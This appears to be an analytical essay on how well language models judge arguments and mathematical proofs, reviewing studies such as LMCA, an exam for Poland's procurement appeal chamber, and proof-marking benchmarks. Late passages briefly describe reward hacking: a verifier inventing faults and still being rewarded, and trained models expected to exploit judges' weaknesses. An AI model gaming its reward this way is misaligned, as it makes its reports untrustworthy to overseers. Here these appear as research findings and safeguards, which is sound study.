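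A blog post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that people can also memorise a definition without being able to use it, as students do to pass exams. Peter, who opposes sexism but recognises only the obvious cases, has a similar problem. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make. But they didn't give the tasks to any people, so they can't show that the gap is unique to models. The blogger guesses that people would fail less often. That seems likely for rhyme schemes but is less obvious for psychological biases, where the examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum about whether the writer was overreacting.

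The researchers also tested whether models were consistent. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate query. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. Despite its consistency, DeepSeek-R1 still failed 39% of the tasks that asked for an example and 52% of the editing tasks. In another test, models graded their own answers to questions they had made up, and o3-mini did slightly worse than average.

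Nobody appears to have repeated the study on current models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examined more than 12,000 evaluations of AI in academic papers and found that the median paper tested a model almost a generation behind the best one available at the time. The potemkin results are good evidence that models from 2024 and early 2025 could define a concept correctly and still misapply it. They don't show how large that gap is now, but they are a reason not to assume that a model that can explain what a circular argument is can also spot one.

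### The exam that three models failed

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes about public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment on an invented case. The official committee awards up to 90 points for substance and 10 for language, and candidates need 50 points to pass. Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark the models' judgments, using the official criteria and a correct legal analysis.

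| Who wrote the judgment | Substance: committee | Substance: GPT-4o | Language: committee | Language: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 |

All three judgments failed with the committee and passed easily with GPT-4o. They disagreed most about the use of legal provisions, for which the committee gave every judgment 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave each one 28. Some of the provisions the models cited were irrelevant, and others didn't exist. GPT-4.1's judgment looked almost exactly like a professional one, but the committee found that the model had invented a legal problem.

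GPT-4o seems to have given high marks to anything that resembled a judgment, whether or not the language was polished. The committee found Bielik's text so terse that it was incomprehensible and said that it lacked legal terminology, yet GPT-4o gave it the same mark for language as the other two and nearly the same total. A judge sensitive to polish should have marked it down, so GPT-4o seems to have responded to neither the merits nor most of the surface.

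The comparison also covers only one case and three judgments, all marked by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. GPT-4o didn't mark any judgments by human candidates, so we can't tell whether it would have given a good one a higher score. The committee's marks may be flawed too. According to Karp and colleagues, it criticised Claude for naming one adjudicator instead of three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the case required only one. All the models received the same case, so either the committee or the account of its comments seems to be wrong. Such a mistake would hardly explain differences of 51 to 77 points in the total marks.

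### People are swayed too

The members of the Polish committee at first had the impression that the models' judgments were legally sound, but changed their minds when they read them closely. This fits with psychological research, cited by Loru and colleagues, showing that people tend to believe statements that are easy to process. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz, for example, found that people were more likely to judge a statement true if its colour made it easy to read against the background. Another cited study, *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that people are more likely to believe a statement they have heard before, even when they know better.

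Lukassen and colleagues mention an earlier study in which fake references and elaborate formatting swayed people as well as models. So a model's susceptibility to surface cues doesn't by itself show that it lacks evaluative competence, unless we are prepared to say the same of people. The relevant questions are how large the effects are and whether the judge can overcome them by taking more care, as the committee did.

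Human fallibility also makes it harder to interpret studies that use people's ratings as the standard. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers often validate model judges against human ratings that are inconsistent. Of three papers it examined that tested how well models judge fluency on the same collection of rated news summaries, only one gave the models the definition of fluency that the human raters had used. The paper also cites evidence that model judges often confuse fluency with relevance. If the human raters confused them too, a model could agree with them closely by making the same mistake.

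## How far do models agree with experts on arguments that have no answer key?

The Aunt Dahlia example comes from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a collection maintained by a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. LMCA is an attempt to get human ratings careful enough to serve as a standard. Its critiques concern positions in philosophy, politics, AI safety and decision theory (the study of rational choice). Researchers can ask a model to rate the same critiques as the experts and measure how far its ratings are from theirs.

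### Why rate arguments and not conclusions?

Nobody has an answer key for whether utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being, is true. Cooper and colleagues think that experts can still rate individual arguments about it. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, and Bob objects that our intuitions about an action depend on more than its consequences and that utilitarianism has problems if the total amount of well-being could be infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that both objections are sensible if Alice hasn't addressed them, and that the one about infinity is nearly irrelevant if she was talking only about finite cases.

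Cooper and colleagues admit that it's hard to give a theoretical reason why arguments should be easier to rate than conclusions. They point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but people on both sides often agree about which arguments are important.

Raters can't always separate the two, though. One text in the collection argues that selecting for a deaf child during IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique of that text appeals to a person-affecting view, on which an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. Many people find such views intuitive, but philosophers have raised serious objections to them. A rater who lowers the critique's score because of those objections is partly judging whether the view is true. The raters tried to balance the two in such cases but didn't always agree on how.

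### What the scores mean

The seven scores in the Aunt Dahlia table have fairly exact definitions. Centrality, for example, measures how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false. Suppose a text argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, that either would make Z true, and that Z is therefore 75% likely. Refuting X would reduce the probability of Z to 50%, a third lower, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3.

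Strength is the score for how well the critique refutes what it attacks. Multiplying it by centrality shows how far the critique refutes the whole position. To get the overall score, the rater starts with this product and adjusts it for qualities such as insight, clarity and accuracy.

Raters can be arbitrary in how they divide credit between a critique's strength and its centrality. One text praises approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, because it supposedly frees them from voting strategically. A critique describes Alice, who likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is confident that C will lose, she should vote only for A, so she still has to think about strategy. One rater gave this critique a strength of 0.94 and a centrality of 0.34, and another gave it 0.67 and 0.50. The products are about 0.32 and 0.34, and both raters gave the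 critique 0.35 overall. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare raters only on the product.

The rubric also contains rules that other experts might not have chosen. For example, a critique gains no strength from saying that most philosophers reject a view, and it should get a very low score if it refutes only one of two equally plausible readings of a position.

The 2025 version had 951 critiques of 442 positions, and models wrote 478 of the critiques. To find hard cases, the researchers generated a large number of critiques and picked many of those on which their best model judges disagreed. Rating a short critique took about 5 to 15 minutes. The raters did not see who had written each critique, though they could often tell when a model had.

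Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the critiques, and five other people rated some. When two raters gave very different scores, they discussed the critique, and either could add a revised rating. Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she disagreed most with the strongest models. This may have caught some mistakes, but it could also have moved the human ratings slightly towards those of the models being tested.

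### Two ways to measure agreement

Cooper and colleagues' main measure in 2025 was the weighted pairwise ranking error, which is calculated for every pair of critiques of the same position. The error is 0 if the model puts the two critiques in the same order as the expert. If the model reverses them, the error is the difference between the expert's two scores, and if it gives both the same score, the error is half that difference. Reversing two critiques that the expert scored almost equally therefore adds little to the error.

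Suppose an expert gives critiques A, B and C overall scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1.

| Pair | Difference between the expert's scores | Model's order | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | Reversed | 0.4 |
| A and C | 0.8 | Same | 0 |
| B and C | 0.4 | Same | 0 |

The error for this position is 0.4 ÷ 3, or about 0.13. The researchers then average the errors for all positions. A judge that rated at random would reverse each pair half the time, so its expected error for this position would be (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.4) ÷ 3 ÷ 2, or about 0.27.

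A model's generosity doesn't affect this measure, because adding 0.2 to every score doesn't change the order. In mean squared error, generosity can outweigh other differences between judges. The experts' average overall score was a bit over 0.3. A judge that gave every critique that score would be useless for telling good critiques from bad ones, but it would have had a lower mean squared error than all but a few of the best models.

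Someone who wants to know whether a critique is any good still needs the absolute score to be about right. Cooper and colleagues' other measure covers this by adding up the differences between two sets of ratings:

distance = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term stands for the size of the difference on that score. If the expert gave the critique less than 0.5 for clarity, the distance is half the difference in overall scores plus half the difference in clarity. For the failed Aunt Dahlia critique, Claude Opus 4 differed from Cooper by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on the product and 1.0 on correctness, so the distance was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73. Claude Opus 4's average distance over the whole collection was 0.242.

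### How close models have come

In 2025 GPT-5 had the lowest ranking error, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Random ratings should reverse about half of the total weight, so GPT-5 reversed a little under a quarter. That is clearly better than guessing, but GPT-5 could still make many mistakes like the one about Aunt Dahlia. Some small models did no better than random.

The prompt for this test included an explanation of the overall score but not the rest of the rubric. A model could therefore have lost points for reading an ambiguous position in a way that the raters' written instructions discouraged.

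On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's ratings were an average distance of 0.139 from Cooper's first ratings, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5's. Two other raters were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was on the critiques they rated (0.159 against 0.204, and 0.151 against 0.211). GPT-5 was not yet as good as a colleague at predicting Cooper's ratings, but the colleagues' ratings were also some distance from Cooper's.

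The current version of LMCA is larger, with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, and it uses a different measure. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model's LMCA score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' ratings, multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means the model's ratings rise and fall exactly in step with the experts', and 0 means there is no relationship. The invented ratings in the table have a correlation of about 0.78, so they would score about 78, but an error of 0.13 doesn't always correspond to a score of 78. We therefore can't use the 2025 figures to measure how much models have improved since.

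Cooper and colleagues published the Conceptual Reasoning Index in August 2026. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and the tests of decision theory and consistency make up 20% each. The consistency test checks, for example, that a model doesn't give A and B together a higher probability than A alone. This check needs no expert opinion about A or B, but a model could pass it by being consistently wrong.

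The best possible LMCA score is probably about 85, because the experts' ratings contain some noise that no judge could predict. With perfect scores on the other two tests, the highest possible index score would then be 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Claude Opus 5 leads the index with 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Its LMCA score must be at least about 56, because it would need that much to reach 73.6 even with perfect scores on the other two tests. Cooper and colleagues write that the best LMCA scores are still well below the ceiling.

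Opus 5 scored higher on the index than Claude Fable 5, even though Fable 5 was Anthropic's best model on many other benchmarks. So a generally more capable model isn't always better at this kind of reasoning. But scores on the index have risen fairly steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027.

### When several experts rate the same critiques

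How closely a model can match the experts depends on how well the experts agree with each other. To measure that agreement, Cooper and colleagues chose 52 critiques at random. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23, without seeing each other's scores. They then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours in meetings, and also in writing. They were supposed to change a rating only for reasons to do with the critique itself, not because they were outnumbered.

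Each rater's average distance from the group's final average was between 0.081 and 0.127 before the discussion, and between 0.058 and 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's distance was 0.169. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-5, because the average includes the raters' own final ratings but not GPT-5's.

Taking more care brought Cooper's ratings closer to the final average. Their distance from it was 0.123 at first and fell to 0.077 after she rechecked most of them, before any discussion. That drop was as large as the difference between GPT-5's ratings and her first ones. She could also consult the best models' verdicts, but thought they helped little compared with looking again.

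Many of the large disagreements arose because raters had interpreted a text differently or had different ideas about how much detail a critique needs to refute a position, not because they disagreed about the quality of the argument. Correctness scores often differed widely because someone had estimated the share of true claims by eye and got it wrong. After the raters discussed the large disagreements, nearly all of them shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters closely agreed on a critique's strength although they had opposite views about whether its conclusion was right. This is the study's best evidence that people can rate an argument without first agreeing on the answer.

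Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters still found each other's interpretations of the text implausible.

Another was about freedom. The position is that lacking money doesn't make anyone less free, because only interference by other people can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Its objection is that it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk, since both have lived under the same constraint for almost their entire lives. Four raters' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the comparison.

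The third was about a proposal that the state make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households with compensation if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. Anyone proposing to relocate households presumably knows that this overrides the households' choice, and the raters disagreed about how much the proposal already accounted for this.

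It's hard to see what would settle the disagreement about freedom. Someone who doesn't share the intuition hasn't made a logical mistake, and the other raters had no further fact to show them. A model that gave the critique 0.7 would agree with most of the raters, but that would show only that it had predicted a common intuition. The failed Aunt Dahlia critique is different, because anyone can check the reason for its low score.

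### Does more reasoning help?

More time to think mostly didn't help models in 2025, even though Cooper's own ratings improved when she checked them again. Cooper and colleagues compared versions of the same model with and without the extended reasoning that developers train models to do before answering. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed at 0.111. Most of the differences were small compared with the margins of error.

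Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that developers trained this reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the habits didn't carry over to philosophy. If so, that would support a defender of the claim who accepts that models learn to check algebra but doubts that they can check an argument with no answer key.

A small test in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, published in August 2026 by researchers working with the LMCA data, had a different result. Claude Opus 4.8's ranking error was 23% lower when it reasoned before giving a rating (0.0501) than when it gave one immediately (0.0651). The error fell less for the smaller Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, from 0.1082 to 0.0997.

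The two results are compatible. In the 2025 test, every model was prompted to think step by step, so even the versions without extended reasoning could work through the critique before giving a score. In the 2026 test, the alternative to reasoning was giving a number straight away. So some reasoning may help even if adding more doesn't. We can't tell from these two tests whether Opus 4.8 makes better use of extended reasoning than the 2025 models did.

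Developers can also train a model's reasoning directly on judging. *J1* describes judges trained by reinforcement learning to think before deciding. The researchers converted judging tasks, including ones about prompts with no verifiable answer, into a form that let a program check the verdict. Their 32-billion-parameter judge beat OpenAI's o3 and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on some judging benchmarks. This fits Cooper and colleagues' guess, since training on the right kind of task seems to matter more than model size, though none of the synthetic training data came from philosophers' arguments about free will.

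### Training a judge on the experts' ratings

The main experiment in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested whether Qwen 3.6-27B could learn to judge critiques by training on the LMCA ratings. Qwen rated each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without any reasoning. Its score for the critique was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability it assigned to each. Training shifted the probabilities towards the expert's rating and the digits near it, so a near miss was penalized less than a large mistake. Qwen received the ratings without any explanation of why a critique was good or bad.

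The researchers divided the data into training and test critiques in five different ways, and training reduced the ranking error on the test critiques every time. On average it closed about half the gap between Qwen and Opus 4.8. On one of the five divisions they also trained Qwen for longer, on 262 critiques instead of 343:

| Language of the test critiques | Before training | After 3 passes through the data | After 12 passes |
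|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

Most of the improvement came from recognising weak critiques. One test set contained 100 critiques that the expert had scored at 0.1 or less. Before training, Qwen gave scores of at least 0.9 to 29% of the 58 model-written critiques and 10% of the 42 human-written ones. After training, it gave none of them a score that high.

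The fluent, confident style of model-written critiques may have raised Qwen's scores for them. But its average score for the weak human-written critiques was also high, at 0.62, so style can't be the only problem. Part of the difference may also come from how the researchers built LMCA. They used model judges to help choose which model-written critiques to include, and added some that those judges had wrongly rated highly. The weak model-written critiques were therefore more likely than usual to be scored too highly by a model.

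Training could have reduced the error just by teaching Qwen to mark down anything that sounded like a model, since most of the model-written critiques are weak. To check this, the researchers tested Qwen on paraphrases and Mandarin translations of the critiques. The trained model kept its advantage on the paraphrases. Qwen's ratings of a critique and its paraphrase were also very close, both before and after training. On the Mandarin translations, the model trained for three passes did worse than the untrained one on two of the five divisions, but longer training greatly improved results on the one division where the researchers tried it.

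These results show that Qwen had not merely memorised wording from the training data. But a critique's length, its structure and the kind of objection it makes can all stay the same when it is paraphrased. Suppose weak critiques often say that a text "ignores" some complexity without naming one. A judge could learn to mark down every such objection, in English or Mandarin, without checking whether the text had ignored something important.

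The researchers would also need to change the arguments themselves, for example by fixing a failed critique or adding a mistake to a good one, and see whether Qwen's verdicts change.

### Did training draw out an ability?

The researchers conclude that models seem "pretty under-elicited", meaning that they can judge conceptual arguments better than their ordinary answers suggest. This is plausible because a few hundred numbers can't contain much philosophy, so Qwen must already have been able to detect whatever separates the good critiques from the bad ones. Training would have taught it to base its ratings on those differences.

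The result also bears on the argument from moral testimony, according to which someone who takes verdicts on trust doesn't learn to handle new cases well. Qwen learned from verdicts without reasons and got better at matching the experts on critiques it hadn't seen. But its pre-training data had already included an enormous number of reasons, so it didn't learn to judge from verdicts alone.

But a model could also learn one person's taste from a few hundred ratings. A student who gets several essays back from a strict examiner can learn what that examiner likes without becoming a better philosopher. Pre-training exposes a model to many people's standards, and Qwen may have learned from the ratings only which of those standards to apply.

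Some of the improvement may have come from learning the rubric, since the training prompt, like the one from 2025, omitted most of it. Qwen could have learned from the scores that appeals to authority earn no credit, or that a vague critique earns little. The researchers could measure this by giving the untrained model the full rubric and seeing how much of the gap between it and the trained model remains.

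Testing models on disputed critiques would help to separate ability from taste. The researchers could train one copy of Qwen on Cooper's ratings and another on Oesterheld's, then test both on critiques that the two scored very differently even after discussion. If each copy's scores were closer to those of the rater it was trained on, it would have learned that rater's taste. If the copies agreed with each other on most critiques and improved mainly where the two raters agreed, that would be better evidence of ability.

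The evidence so far points slightly towards ability rather than taste. Qwen improved most on critiques rated near zero, and the experts found that disagreements at the ends of the scale usually had a clear cause. Between about 0.2 and 0.8, two raters could sometimes find no concrete reason for their different scores. If Qwen had mainly learned taste, we might expect more of the improvement to come from this middle range.

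The researchers hope to use such judges to train other models to reason better. They expect those models to exploit the judges' weaknesses, which would be a much harder test than paraphrasing of whether the judges had learned to assess an argument's merits.

### Other standards for judging arguments

LMCA's ratings are unusually careful, but they rely on a few people's opinions. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) instead used a formula to score the arguments in 19 online debates and the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*. Earlier researchers had marked which of these arguments support or attack which others. Every argument starts with a score of 0.5. Its supporters raise the score and its attackers lower it, and those with higher scores have more effect. Four models from 2024 read the arguments without the support and attack markings and tried to reproduce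 the formula's ranking.

With simple instructions, the average correlation between the models' rankings and the formula's was only 0.11 in the online debates. It rose to 0.32 when the models had to reason step by step, and to 0.46 when they also saw three worked examples. The better prompts also reduced the models' tendency to judge arguments by length and position. The models did worse on long debates.

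The formula doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but it is a strange standard of merit because an argument's content has no effect on its score. A foolish argument that nobody answered keeps its 0.5, while an excellent one can fall below that because it attracted several replies. A model that correctly ranked the excellent argument higher would lose points. So these results reflect how well the models followed the structure of a debate more than how well they assessed its arguments.

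Other collections use far more human ratings but with less care. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 33 earlier datasets into 46 tasks, nine of which concern the quality of arguments. A model might have to choose the better of two arguments, or rate one as low, medium or high. Given no examples, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.383 out of 1 on these nine tasks, and a version more than four times larger scored 0.373. Random guessing would score about 0.41 if all answers were equally common.

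That looks terrible, but it may reflect the ratings as much as the models. Some of these datasets contain arguments of only one or two sentences, rated by crowd workers, and Cooper and colleagues consider them relatively shallow. When an argument has little to assess, even a very good judge may be unable to predict a crowd worker's rating. When raters agree closely on longer arguments, as in LMCA, their ratings provide a standard for judging whether a model is right or wrong.

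### Would other experts agree?

LMCA's raters agree with each other fairly well, but they have a lot in common. They helped write or refine the same rubric, discussed many of the same critiques and share an interest in decision theory and the risks of AI. The collection also relies heavily on one rater, Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the current version. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so at least 782 critiques have only one rating. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results, particularly on critiques that appeal to intuition.

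Experts can also share a mistake, as gravitational-wave physicists once did about gravity gradients. If LMCA's raters all underrate some kind of argument, no measurement will correct them. A model trained on their ratings would learn to underrate it too, and a model that judged it fairly would get a lower score.

This becomes more of a problem as models improve. When GPT-4o disagreed with the experts, the experts were probably right. But a model that is about as good as the experts will sometimes disagree because it has noticed something they missed, and LMCA will count this as an error. We can't use the estimated ceiling of 85 to tell whether a model has reached the limit of the experts' consistency or has started to judge better than they do.

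To test how much of the agreement is specific to this community, philosophers of religion, lawyers and economists from outside it could rate the same critiques using the same rubric. I expect most of them would reject the failed objection about Aunt Dahlia and disagree much more about the person born without legs.

 

When a model disagrees with the experts, they could also read its reasons, without knowing whether a model or a colleague wrote them, and then rate the critique again. Cooper did something like this in 2025 and found that the models' verdicts added little to her own second look. If experts changed their minds as often after reading a newer model's reasons as after reading a colleague's, and the changes held up under further checking, the model's remaining disagreements with them would no longer be good evidence that it judges badly.

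## Are models' judgements right where the truth can be checked?

When a model and an expert disagree about whether lacking money makes someone less free, nobody can show that either of them is wrong. Disputes about mathematical proofs are usually easier to settle. If one marker accepts a proof and another finds a false step in it, the second can point to the step. Mathematicians can also translate a proof into a language such as Lean so that a program can check every line. But they still write most proofs in ordinary prose, which somebody has to read to check.

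### Marking proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that models wrote for competition problems. Thirteen experts, who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or come close to selection for it, marked the proofs correct or incorrect. One error they had to catch was in a proof by DeepSeek's R1, where the surrounding steps look like competent mathematics. R1 correctly showed that a sum S was at least 3, then concluded that 3 − S/3 was at least 2. But a larger S makes 3 − S/3 smaller, so the expression is at most 2 and the proof fails.

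The researchers then had models mark 292 of the proofs, of which 36% were correct. GPT-5's verdict matched the human verdict on 89.3% of them. GPT-4.1's matched on 61.4%, which is lower than the 64% a judge would get by rejecting every proof.

Two experts marked about a tenth of the whole collection, and they agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. If each expert makes mistakes independently at a rate p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

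(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, so p ≈ 0.05

By the same reasoning, GPT-5's error rate was about 6%, so it marked these proofs about as well as one of the experts. The calculation underestimates error rates if experts and models tend to overlook the same errors, because they would then agree on a wrong verdict. They might, since most disagreements between the experts arose when one of them had missed something.

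*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a harder task, Google DeepMind's IMO-GradingBench. Models had to sort 1,000 proofs into four grades (correct, almost, partial and incorrect) without a reference solution or a marking scheme. The grades were about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best model, OpenAI's o3, was right 54.0% of the time.

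Experts also find fine-grained marking difficult. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions and had two experts mark 48 of the altered solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark only 58% of the time, but were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Even so, they agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 models agreed with them.

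Models do better when they only have to pass or fail a proof and can see a correct solution. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested this on proofs from IMO-GradingBench. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the human decision on 85.5% of a sample of 200, whereas failing every proof would have matched it on 71.5%. Grayzel also had three cheaper models mark all 1,000 proofs. The human marker had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three models passed.

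### Which way do the mistakes go?

Someone who relies on a model to check proofs usually cares more about the bad proofs it accepts than the good ones it rejects. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts had read each proof to the end and identified its first fatal error, if it had one.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reasons |
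|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Opus 4.8 accepted most of the flawed proofs. GPT-5.5 caught far more of them, but it also rejected about a fifth of the valid ones, nearly always because it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as an error. A verdict can also be correct for the wrong reasons. The last column shows that when GPT-5.5 rejected a flawed proof, its reasons did not match the experts' analysis about a quarter of the time.

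The models would go wrong less often on ordinary proofs than in this test, because Kong and colleagues removed proofs that were easy to judge and kept plausible ones on which a model judge had been inconsistent. But people most need reliable marking when a plausible proof has a hidden flaw.

Instructions also affect whether models err towards accepting or rejecting. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found that telling models to check every step strictly made them reject many correct proofs. When models accepted flawed proofs, they often either repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, or supplied the missing argument themselves and gave the proof credit for it.

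One of the researchers' remedies was to ask the model to repair the proof, then fail the proof if the repair was substantial. Using 12 such prompts, GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, found nearly all of the errors in 140 flawed proofs. The model therefore had the mathematical ability to find errors that it missed with an ordinary prompt. However, the researchers had developed the prompts on these proofs, and some prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

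A strict enough procedure can make acceptances fairly trustworthy. *QED* (2026) describes a system for proving open problems in which GPT-5.5 checked 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17. Experts in the relevant fields accepted all 17. This is encouraging, but even if one in six of the system's acceptances were wrong on average, it would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 17. We also don't know how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

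### How to train a verifier

Rewarding a model for correct final answers doesn't necessarily make it good at marking. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained this way often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws. A model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and the reward is the same. They therefore trained a model specifically to mark proofs:

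1. Experts scored proofs that a model had written. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof got 0.
2. The verifier (the model in training) read a problem and a proof, wrote an analysis of any faults, and gave a score.
3. The training rewarded scores close to the expert's. If the expert's score was s and the verifier's was s′, the reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, provided that the output followed the required format.

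The third step has a loophole. A verifier that correctly gives a flawed proof a score of 0 gets the full reward even if it has invented the fault it describes. To close this loophole, the researchers had experts score the analyses too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's proof scores stayed the same.

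Shao and colleagues next used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. That model also had to assess its own proof, and its reward was 0.76 × the proof's score + 0.24 × the quality of the self-assessment. This makes honesty pay:

- If the proof is worthless and the model calls it perfect, the reward is 0.
- If the proof is worthless and the model accurately explains why, the reward is 0.24.
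- If the proof is perfect and the model accurately says so, the reward is 1.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. In the last two rounds of training, the researchers replaced the human markers with a procedure that ran the verifier many times on each proof. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the harshest analyses, the proof got their low score. If it confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof got 1. Experts confirmed that the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

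### What this does to premise 1

According to premise 1, models learn to evaluate from human evaluative discourse. DeepSeek-R1 is a clearer exception than DeepSeekMath-V2, because its training compared final answers with known solutions. DeepSeekMath-V2's training used experts' scores, which are human verdicts, so a defender of the premise could count them as more discourse.

Counting the scores as discourse would keep premise 1 true but make premise 2 false, since premise 2 says that learning from the discourse yields only the ability to produce more of it. The verifier learned from scores and then helped to find correct proofs for problems outside its training data. If the defender says instead that the scores are not discourse, because they record whether a proof works, then premise 1 is false of this model.

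The last two rounds were further removed from human evaluation, since no person had assessed those proofs. But the labels came from models that had learned from experts' scores, so a type of error that the verifier always missed could go uncorrected. Shao and colleagues found that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements.

### Do solving and judging go together?

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that checking an answer is not always easier than finding one. Confirming that a completed sudoku follows the rules is much easier than completing it. But anyone can draw two networks with different structures by giving one more links than the other. Deciding whether two tangled networks that somebody else has drawn have the same structure can be much harder, because the judge can't choose an easy case as the solver can.

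Kong and colleagues compared models' ability to prove results with their ability to mark proofs. Each model attempted 31 doctoral-level problems and marked 91 proofs of the same results. A verdict counted only if both it and its reasons matched the experts'.

| Model | Own proofs correct | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.1% | 53.3% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8% | 96.5% | 47.2% |
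| GLM-5.2 | 36.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.7% | 95.9% | 32.5% |

Of the 11 models tested, GPT-5.5 was the best at proving but rejected almost half of the valid proofs when marking. GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu, proved far fewer results but had the best overall marking score. Skill at proving correlated strongly with rejecting flawed proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean the same order) but only weakly with the overall marking score (0.21). With only 11 models, the weaker figure is very uncertain.

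So models that are better at mathematics tend to mark proofs more strictly, but not always more fairly. GPT-5.5 also missed errors of a kind it seldom made. Only two of its 94 failed proofs in a larger test failed because of structural flaws, such as an incomplete argument, but such flaws accounted for 25 of the 112 bad proofs it accepted.

The opposite case, in which a model can mark solutions to problems it can't solve, is easiest to find when the model is given a correct solution. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Flash, a cheap model, to mark much stronger models' attempts to prove research-level theorems in computer science. Flash is given the published proof, and an attempt passes if at least three of four checks accept it. According to *TCSAlgBench* (2026), this procedure was over 90% accurate on 100 proofs that experts had marked. Flash still has to recognise valid proofs that differ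 from the published one, but it doesn't have to find a proof itself.

Seeing a solution doesn't always help a model judge a proof. GPT-5 did no better at judging Dekoninck and colleagues' proofs with a solution (89.0%) than without one (89.3%). Some mistakes, such as the one in R1's inequality, are visible without knowing how to prove the result.

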